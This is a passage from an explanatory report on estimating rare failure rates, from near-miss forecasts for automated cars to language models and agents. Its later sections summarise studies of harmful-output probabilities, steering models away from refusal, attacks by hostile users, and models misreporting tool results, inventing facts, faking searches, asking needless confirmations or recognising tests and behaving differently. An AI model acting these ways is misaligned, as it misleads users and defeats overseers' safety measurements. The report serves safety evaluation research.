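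P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

The scale σ describes how large a typical excess is, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y ÷ σ), and each equal step towards a collision cuts the number of events by the same factor. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, while a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at an excess of σ ÷ |ξ|, so larger excesses have zero probability under the model.

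Suppose a fleet records 40 encounters under 1.5 seconds per 10,000 km, with a scale of 0.3 seconds. The forecast is 40 × P(excess > 1.5), which depends on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Expected encounters under 1.0 s | Expected crashes per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 7.6 | 0.27 |
| −0.1 | 6.5 | 0.04 |
| −0.2 | 5.3 | 0 |

Driving 10,000 km would not be enough to distinguish these shapes, since a count of six or seven encounters under one second fits all of them. Yet their crash forecasts range from no crashes to about one every 14,000 km. The standard error of the shape is roughly (1 + ξ) ÷ √n for *n* encounters, or about 0.16 for 40 encounters. A 95% interval of ±0.05 requires about 1,500 encounters, or some 380,000 km. If the best estimate were zero, the forecast would then lie between about 0.13 and 0.46 crashes per 10,000 km with the scale held fixed. That is still imprecise,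 but a large fleet covers the required distance in a day or so.

A safety case should never report the zero in the last row. At that shape the tail happens to end exactly at the point of collision, and a slightly different estimate would make crashes possible again. The safety case should instead report an upper limit that accounts for uncertainty in both the shape and the scale.

Analysts can also test the choice of threshold. If the model fits at 1.5 seconds, it should also fit at 1.0 second, with the same shape and a scale of σ + 0.5ξ. If the shape changes markedly as the threshold gets stricter, that suggests the sample includes ordinary driving.

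### Do the forecasts match recorded crashes?

Known crash rates provide a rough check on the forecast. In the example, a shape parameter of zero implies about 43 crashes per million miles, 13 times the American rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Unreported light contacts could explain some of the difference, but a forecast this high would be suspicious for an ordinary driver.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, used observed near misses to forecast right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. They made the forecasts without crash records, then compared them with the records. At seven junctions, the forecast fell within the confidence interval from the recorded crashes. This is modest support for forecasting crashes from near misses, because single junctions have so few crashes that the intervals are wide,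 and five forecasts still fell outside them. The forecasts also varied widely because the observation periods were short.

In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation and Implications for Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied extreme value theory to recordings of ordinary driving and found that the estimated collision frequency depended strongly on how they measured closeness to a collision. A team could therefore get a favourable forecast by trying several measures, so it should choose one before seeing the results.

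Both studies cover human drivers, and the method is weakest when applied to automated cars. It assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, which is reasonable for a car that brakes a little late. But a car that never detects a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, and it may have no record of near misses with undetected pedestrians, because the distances come from its own sensors. The cars that entered the closed lanes may have done so without coming close to anything. Forecasts from near misses are most credible when they cover one type of conflict at a time and a separate sensor measures the distances, and they leave out the conditions a system fails to detect.

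### New software, new cities and changing streets

A rate measured in real operation describes the software versions and places it came from. Waymo pools its miles across software releases, arguing that each release alone would have too few miles for firm conclusions and that studies of other safety technologies also pool versions. Pooling is fair for judging the technology's effect so far, but it hides recent changes. About 50 million of the 271.3 million miles date from April to June 2026. If the injury rate had doubled in those months, the overall advantage would have dropped only from 82% to about 79%, even though the quarter would have had about 67 injury crashes instead of 34.

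In a new city, evidence about common events builds up quickly, but evidence about serious crashes takes longer. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) first included Atlanta in June. By the end of that month, Waymo's cars there had been in about seven injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 56. That is already strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes. They had no serious crashes, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction, but average drivers would have had only about two, with a 15% chance of none.

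Operators can watch for a rise with a running total called a cumulative sum. At its recent mileage, Waymo would expect about 11 injury crashes a month. To detect a doubling, an analyst updates the total *S* each month:

S = max(0, previous S + crashes − 16)

The 16 is (22 − 11) ÷ ln 2, the value that best separates a mean of 11 from a mean of 22. In normal months the total stays near zero. If the rate doubles, the total rises by about six a month and reaches an alarm level of 10 in about two months. False alarms at that level would be at least 1,000 months apart on average. As the fleet grows, the analyst has to raise the expected numbers in proportion to the miles driven.

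The same method would take years to detect a doubling in serious crashes, because Waymo has only about one every 90 million miles. Near misses can give an earlier warning, as long as the update hasn't changed how near misses relate to crashes, for instance by making the car follow more closely but brake harder.

Inputs can also drift while the software stays the same. If snow affected 1% of the Tokyo camera's approaches instead of 0.41%, its expected failure rate would rise from 0.018% to 0.030%. The team can detect this shift from weather and location logs before anyone finds a misreading. But those logs don't capture changes within a category. If the city installs lamps of a new design, the logs will still record a red light on a clear day, and the team can find a problem only by checking the camera's readings.

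After a major update or a move to a new city, the safest practice is to start a separate count at zero, keep the old rate as a baseline, and rely on earlier evidence only as far as there is good reason to believe the system is no worse than before. In a large fleet, the new count quickly becomes informative, but a worse release could cause many extra crashes in that time. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. Over that distance, average human drivers would cause about 15 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars usually have fewer than three. If a new release drove no better than people, the count would reveal it within a week or so, after about a dozen extra injury crashes. Trying the release on a twentieth of the fleet first would take longer to reveal the problem but would let the company stop it before the whole fleet was affected.

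People outside the company can hardly do such monitoring yet. IIHS considers current data collection too poor to track a large expansion continuously, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash description by hand cannot keep up with growing fleets. They want companies to report miles by month, place and type of operation, with one main record per crash. Adding the software version to each record would let outsiders compare each release with the last.

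## How is the frequency of rare failures estimated for language models and agents?

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) points out that failures too unlikely to appear in testing will still occur once the public uses a language model, because the model receives so many messages. Records of public use would eventually show how often these failures happen, but only after they had caused harm. A forecast made before release has to account for both the questions people will ask and the answers the model may give.

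### Unusual questions and unusual answers

Unlike the Tokyo camera, a language model can give different outputs for the same input. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each at random from the probabilities it has calculated. The same query can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The failure rate is again a sum, this time over queries *x*:

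P(failure per message) = Σ P(x) × p(x)

P(x) is how often people send the query x. The other factor, p(x), is the share of the model's answers to x that fail, called the query's elicitation probability.

Suppose one model always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it answers a query. Both fail once per million queries on average. A developer who finds a query that makes the first model fail can train the model to handle it, and resending a harmless query never causes a failure. The second model has no specific bad query to find, and anyone who sends it the same query 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of causing a failure.

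In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a test can miss if it checks only one answer per query. They sent 313 harmful queries to five open models, without tricks to get around safety training, and an automated judge marked the answers. The table shows the share of queries that got a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next token, and the share that got at least one harmful answer among 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

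| Model | Likeliest answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of queries that drew at least one harmful answer, even if it was only one in 10,000. A model can therefore score 74% and still refuse nearly every time.

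The column is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would get at least one flag on 63% of queries. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. If its false alarms are about equally common for all five models, they can't explain most of the 74%.

Small changes in wording can also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the queries 25 times each without changing the meaning. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated probability was about one in a million for the original and 19% for the worst rewrite. A precise measurement of p(x) for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings of the same request.

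### Forecasting the worst query

Most early work on estimating these probabilities dealt with unusual inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied tiny models with one to four layers that always chose the most likely token. They estimated how often random inputs made a model choose a particular token, using tokens whose probability of being chosen was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model and checked the estimates against results from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

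Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, gave the best estimates, but it usually gives zero if the search finds no such input. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't need to find one. It splits the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent and recombines them across samples, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

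Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, moved from single tokens to harmful behaviour in commercial models. They estimate p(x) for each test query, even if the model never misbehaved in the test, and use the highest values to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities.
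2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. For *n* queries in use, set the share to 1 ÷ n and solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a. Then convert it back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the fitted line gives the worst query in 100 a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Because the line is straight in the score, each further tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

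| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory and corresponds to the near-miss model with a shape of zero. Jones and colleagues assume this shape instead of estimating it, although a shape slightly different from zero can change the forecast a lot, as it did for near misses. The forecast also depends heavily on the few queries that determine the line. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

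The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

1 − Π (1 − p(xᵢ)), with the product over all *n* queries

This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

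Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

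Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Its bias towards caution is useful, but a developer who relied on the forecast alone would still be falsely reassured about one time in three.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model, while finding a probability of one in a million by sampling takes millions of answers per query. But the measurement leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 whole answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

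All of this assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. That is plausible for ordinary use over a few weeks if the test queries come from recent traffic, but much less plausible for attackers, who change their queries when the old ones fail. The largest sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further than anyone checked.

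Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on unseen queries, using estimates for whole answers rather than for a fixed text. They split 7,725 rewritten queries at random, and forecasts made from 30% of them agreed well with results from the other 70%. But each of the 309 original requests had 25 rewrites, so almost every request probably had versions in both parts. This makes the test weak evidence about new requests, though it is good evidence about new wordings.

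### Sampling from a modified model

When the query is fixed and only the answer varies, a tester can use importance sampling by drawing answers from a copy of the model modified to fail more often. As in the simulated traffic, each failure's weight is a product of ratios. Each ratio is a token's probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. If the original gives every token in a 200-token answer a probability 5% lower than the copy does, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Small differences per token can therefore make the weights vary widely between answers, which makes the estimate unstable.

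Angell and colleagues build the copy by steering. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then add the difference to its activity as it writes, which makes it less likely to refuse. To control the weights, they can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. After the switch every ratio is 1, so only the first few tokens affect the weight. This works well if those tokens largely determine whether the model will refuse. They use a version of the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mixture and when to switch.

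With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often answers to harmless but leading questions contained flattery or made-up facts, and the gains were largest where these were rare. The estimates for the rarest failures could not be checked well, because 10,000 plain samples contain too few of them.

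Steering needs examples of the failure, which are hard to collect if it almost never happens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the copy to raise a substitute score, which can be calculated for any output, even one without a failure. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and it increases when the importance weights become too uneven. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the score could be the probability of a delete command. The copy would then produce many delete commands without the extra permissions, but the final count would ignore these because the score doesn't define the failure.

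The tests used events simple enough to verify, mainly whether a given token appears anywhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. A model's own token probabilities give precise reference values for such events, down to one in a billion. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, and outputs of 50 tokens, the trained copy needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling would need 92 million. With training included, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events in this range.

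The advantage shrank quickly for more complicated events. When three given tokens all had to appear, in any order, the best overall gain was a factor of 11. For the more common of these events, training took more computation than it saved. Yang and colleagues tested the method only on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They showed that it works for events with a probability of one in a billion, but an agent's run can be thousands of tokens long, and they have not yet shown that the method works for the failures people worry about.

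If the score favours one way of failing, the copy can miss others, like low sun in the driving simulation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their check on the weights may not reveal these missed failures. Both methods also need access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't apply them to most commercial models.

### Which questions count?

Turning an estimate of p(x) into a failure rate requires a distribution of queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their program draws a random point in an abstract space, converts it to a string of tokens using a small open model, and sends the string to the model under test. It then uses subset simulation to move towards strings that cause more extreme behaviour, such as very long answers. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so it also worked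 on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

Since everyone can use the same invented distribution, the results are useful for comparing models. But people don't write random strings of tokens, and the estimates changed considerably when Eshra and colleagues used a different small model. They warn against reading the estimates as frequencies in real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use what people actually wrote. Their method, developed at OpenAI, replays old conversations with a new model:

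1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have an automated judge count the known kinds.
4. Use each rate as a forecast, and measure real traffic with the same judge after release.

The sample in effect supplies P(x), as a fleet's logs supply a car's operational profile. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover those uses.

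For the earlier releases, the researchers made the comparison afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### Forecasts against later traffic

The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around a factor of ten or more, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

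| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using web search as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

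In the first row, the rate tripled, as the replay predicted. The largest error is in the last row, an underestimate by a factor of 21. Across all 20 kinds, the forecast was too low for 12 and too high for seven.

A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The replay's forecast was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay was closer for 8. Williams and colleagues emphasise these larger changes because they matter most for a release decision. That is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change this much, so can't tell which forecasts to trust more.

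Replay predicted the direction of large changes in the rate of prohibited content more often than OpenAI's ordinary safety tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 large changes across the releases, replay predicted the direction of 12, and the difficult prompts predicted the direction of seven.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay, not from a change in what people asked. Replay error explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they say they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts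 should be better, but confirming that will require another release.

Changes in how people use a model could still make the estimates less accurate. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. A new feature can also attract requests that no old conversation contains. The method also replays only one reply, so it misses what happens when a user reacts to the new model's answer, though early experiments with several replies brought no meaningful improvement.

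### The floor at 1 in 200,000

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, a sample of 200,000 messages with no failures shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 67,000. At the billion messages a day assumed earlier, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 5,000 times a day.

Finding a new kind of failure takes even more data, because a single odd reply may go unnoticed. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind with at least ten examples among about 700,000 real conversations. They could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. In one encouraging case, a search of replayed conversations would have found a failure new to GPT-5.1, using web search as a calculator, before release. But that failure was fairly common,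 and one success is little evidence about rarer ones.

More replays would lower the floor but require more computation. Williams and colleagues suggest applying importance sampling to the questions, by replaying more of the conversations that are likely to produce failures. Angell and colleagues apply it to the answers, and want to try their method on a realistic distribution of ordinary prompts. Combining the two approaches would cover both factors in the sum, and seems the most promising way to estimate rates below the floor.

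### Public conversations

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

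That accuracy is surprisingly good for predictions based on conversations two to three years old, but it depends on the kind of failure. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) singled out the six kinds most relevant to agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished a task. The prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so the sample contains few long tasks that use tools.

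### Agents and their tools

An agent's failure rate depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 100,000 actions and a task takes 200 actions, about one task in 500 includes a harmful action. A rate per reply, which is natural for a chatbot, would make such an agent look much safer than it is.

Replaying an agent's work is also harder because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. The files it edited have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. This second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and network services that it could read but not change.

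They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model was given a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in simulation, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the real runs. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for a model whose real runs are available, but weaker evidence for a new model, because the original run helps less once the new model takes a different path.

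### A share of hostile users

Old conversations contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, instead assume that a share η of users are hostile and that the rest never cause the failure:

P(failure per message) ≈ η × P(failure | attack)

In one study, automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on how many attempts the attacker had already made. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, and hostile users send as many messages as everyone else, there would be 5 to 25 successful attacks per 100,000 messages.

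The method estimates this rate by subset simulation, and takes the score it needs from the internal activity of a second model that judges whether answers are unsafe. A high score isn't quite the same as a failure, so Wang and colleagues correct the result with labelled examples:

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score high. Suppose 8 answers in 10,000 score high, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%. The failure rate is then 8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 5 in 10,000.

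The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the small difference is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the error rose to about 42%. It fell to 2.9% only after they recalculated precision and recall for the new style, which a developer can't do for a style nobody has seen yet.

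The share of hostile users, η, is a bigger problem because the estimated failure rate is proportional to it. If η could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, however well the simulation works. The formula is most useful for calculating the failure rate at several values of η, and a developer who uses it that way should report the whole range.

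### Mistakes by the judge

People can't read millions of answers, so nearly all these methods rely on another model to decide which ones are failures. If *r* is the true failure rate, *c* the share of failures the judge catches, and *f* the share of good answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate is:

measured rate = r × c + (1 − r) × f

When failures are rare, the judge's false positives can outnumber the real failures it catches. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000. Out of a million answers, it flags 9 real failures and about 100 good answers, so the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate.

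In this case people can recheck all 109 flagged answers in about a day, after which the estimate is only 10% too low. Missed failures are harder to find, because only one of the million or so unflagged answers is a failure. Testers can plant known failures, as with the camera's judge, but this tests the judge only on kinds of failure they already know.

Importance sampling makes false alarms more damaging. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers from a modified model to estimate a rate of one in a million. If the judge flags one harmless answer with a weight of 1, that answer alone adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate. Testers should therefore check the flagged answers with the largest weights by hand.

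Some comparisons can't reveal the judge's errors. Williams and colleagues used the same judge for the forecasts and the later traffic, so if it misses half of all made-up facts, the forecast and measured failure rates are both too low but still agree. The correction by Wang and colleagues can't reveal these errors either, because the judge also decides which answers in their labelled examples count as failures.

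A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, first with one OpenAI model as judge and then with another. Only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but both judges might be biased towards OpenAI's models, a risk Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge for their main judge.

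Judges also do better when they can see the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Without that reasoning, the error in forecasting how often models conceal uncertainty roughly tripled, although the average error across all kinds of misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. If future models write out their reasoning less fully or less clearly, measured rates of deception could fall while the true rates stay the same.

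### Models that recognise tests

A failure rate measured in tests predicts the rate in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. A camera can't distinguish a test track from a street in a way that affects its behaviour, but language models can often tell when they are being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate would be 1 in 100,000, and running more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

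Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own conversations and tasks came from real use or from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The researchers also searched its written reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test, and found them in 27% of runs in one set of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

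Replay therefore seems to avoid most of this problem, at least for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat. Searching the written reasoning can't show whether a model recognised a test without writing so. The labels are better evidence, because they measure whether the model can tell a test from real use when asked. But replay can't measure failures that occur less often than its minimum detectable rate. To study rarer and more serious failures, testers still have to stage the situation, and GPT-5.2 recognised staged tests almost every time.
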